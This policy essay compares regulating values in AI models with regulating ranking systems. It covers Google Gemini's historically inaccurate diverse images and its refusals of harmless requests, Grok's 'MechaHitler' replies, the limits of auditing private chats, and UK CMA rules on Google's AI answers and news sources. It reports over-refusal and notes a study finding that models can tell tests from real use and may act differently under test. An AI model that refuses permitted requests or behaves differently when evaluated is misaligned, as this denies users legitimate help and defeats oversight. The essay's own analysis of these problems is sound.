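In February 2024 users of Gemini, Google's AI model, asked it for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and got soldiers of several races in Nazi-era uniforms. Google stopped the model from generating images of people on February 22. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the next day that Google had tuned it to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may well want a range. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

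A ranking rule does less damage when it misfires like this. If a streaming service pushes a locally made comedy into the results for a search about the Second World War, the viewer sees an irrelevant film, but the film is unchanged. With Gemini, the value altered the content of the picture and made it false.

The other case concerns Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. In early July 2025 xAI told Grok, in its published instructions, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness that day. It later blamed a separate software change, live for 16 hours, that had restored some old instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was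 answering, which it did even when the post was extremist.

Each of those instructions seems manageable alone, but nobody can calculate how two of them will act together across millions of conversations. In a ranking system, an engineer can calculate how a bonus of 0.22 will change a row of films. xAI's explanation is plausible, but the company had a reason to blame a software error, and outsiders could not repeat the test.

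No law required Google's tuning or xAI's instructions, so these episodes show that a value can misfire in an AI model but provide no evidence about how companies behave under a mandate. A company facing a penalty might test more carefully. But Google was free to switch the feature off, and a company with a legal duty to express a value might not be. The Gemini episode influenced later rules, since the American purchasing order of 2025 cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

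### No common page

People noticed both failures quickly because the outputs were public. Grok was replying in public, and Gemini's users posted the images it generated. But most conversations with chatbots are private, and each can be different.

Personalized menus already pose part of this problem, but they draw on a known catalog and have a limited number of places. A conversation can cover any topic, and an answer may depend on what the user wrote an hour earlier. The Meta settlement was based on counting impressions, which has no obvious equivalent in conversation unless the company first decides which answers involve the value in question.

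Regulators can test chatbots more easily than ranking systems because they can put the same question to a model thousands of times, in any wording, without spending weeks building up a viewing history for a test account. Such testing finds common failures but can easily miss rare ones. If one conversation in 10,000 breaks a rule, 1,000 test conversations will miss the problem about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of finding at least one violation requires about 30,000 test conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would produce 10,000 violations.

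The model may also behave differently during a test. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish tests from real use, though not as well as people could. A ranking system treats a test account like any similar account unless somebody programs it to do otherwise.

A regulator would need the company's records to learn what happens in real conversations. Those records contain medical worries, family quarrels and political opinions, so reading them is much more intrusive than learning which programmes someone skipped. A company could use software to classify conversations and report only totals, but then the regulator would have to trust the classifier.

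### When an assistant chooses the news

Ranking systems and AI models overlap when an assistant answers a question about the news. The assistant typically searches for articles, picks some of them, and writes an answer based on them, a process called grounding. Picking the articles is a form of ranking, and a law could regulate it much as it regulates a search engine. Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025) describes the shift from tools that only direct people to information to tools that write the answer.

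Britain has the most developed rules for this overlap, the conduct rules that its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has imposed on Google. Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision of June 3, Google must let publishers keep their pages out of its AI search features and out of the training of its AI models. It may not lower publishers in ordinary results for opting out. It must also take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, give users a way to reach them, and tell publishers how often their content appears in AI answers and how many people click. Controls for individual pages need a nine-month implementation period, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*.

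The CMA's draft guidance would have had Google credit sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that this was inherently hard to determine and could force it to show dozens of irrelevant sources. The CMA agreed that the term was ambiguous and the technical problem real, and it dropped the provision. It is easy to check whether a film appears in a row of recommendations, but an article may contribute anything from a date or a turn of phrase to the whole argument of an answer.

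The CMA also dropped a requirement to publish measurements of how factual the answers are. Its reasons included that generated answers are probabilistic and cannot always be completely accurate, and that only Google would have had to publish the figures. Google must still explain how it measures factuality. The CMA most readily kept the parts of the rule that came from ordinary search, such as those on impressions and clicks.

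Two weeks later the CMA required Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features. For example, Google may not favor a publisher for buying advertising. This is closer to the old American ban on airline bias than to a prominence rule, since it guarantees nobody a place. According to the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), some companies wanted "objective" defined by standards that outsiders could verify, but the CMA considered the plain meaning clear enough. For a new feature, Google has up to six months before it must apply the same criteria to its own products as to other companies' products.

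The decision gives publishers a formal way to object that readers don't have. If at least 50 publishers complain about a major ranking change within 30 business days, Google has to notify the CMA.

Neither requirement favors trustworthy news, and the right to withdraw could work against it. In 2023 the BBC said it had blocked OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects web pages. *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and the women's magazine *Marie Claire* than on the BBC. The BBC's decision to block the crawler may be part of the reason. A government could not easily make an assistant promote a broadcaster that refuses to let the assistant use its reports.

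Public broadcasters still want binding prominence rules. Noel Curran, head of their international association, the European Broadcasting Union, calls for EU rules that cover AI assistants in *It's time to get prominence right* (2026). In 2025, 7% of online news consumers used assistants for news, as did 15% of those under 25. On televisions, Curran wants public broadcasters' apps to be among the most visible on the first screen. For assistants, he asks that public broadcasters' content be "cited, attributed and linked back". That is a much smaller demand, since an assistant could meet it without using public broadcasters any more often.

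A citation duty would give broadcasters credit but may not bring them many visitors. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

The British government shares some of these worries. DCMS cites BBC research in which 51% of AI answers about the news had significant problems, and 19% of those citing the BBC introduced factual errors. The BBC has an interest in the subject, and its figures, published in February 2025, describe much older models. The government also wants any news prominence rules to be able to evolve with AI.

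CCIA's *Supplementary Input to Watch this Space* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which prominence rules make a voice assistant read out an approved broadcaster's headline instead of answering a factual question. Only a badly written rule would require that. A rule about which sources an assistant consults would leave it free to answer the question, but users would have trouble noticing the preference, whereas on a screen they can see that the BBC comes first.

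Newspapers have a different objection. News Media Europe's *Audiovisual Prominence Rules and the Threat to the Written Word* (2026) warns that extending the EU's audiovisual prominence rules to services that mix formats would promote video at the expense of text. This would be especially odd in a written AI answer, because the assistant might have to favor a television report over the newspaper investigation it was based on. According to MLex's *EU, UK digital rules fall short on AI overviews risks* (2026), two think tanks, Interface and IPPR, argue that competition enforcement is the most effective way to limit Google's power over news because the main EU and British laws on digital services are not equipped to deal with AI summaries.

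Germany may go further. *Eckpunkte Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrag (DMStV)* (Rundfunkkommission, 2025) outlines a new media treaty, as agreed by the German states in October 2025. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes measures, apparently for that treaty, that include mandatory citations and links in AI answers and plausibility checks of those answers against reliable sources. An inspector could verify a link in seconds, but a plausibility check requires a list of reliable sources and someone to decide whether a sentence that none of them contains is consistent with what they reported.

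In a legal opinion for the media authorities, the German lawyers Oster and Busch examine whether an AI answer is the company's own content or a way of passing on other people's. Rules for publishers and speakers fit the company's own content better, while the rules for search engines are the natural starting point for content it passes on. An answer can also combine the two, for example by quoting two newspapers and then adding its own conclusion.
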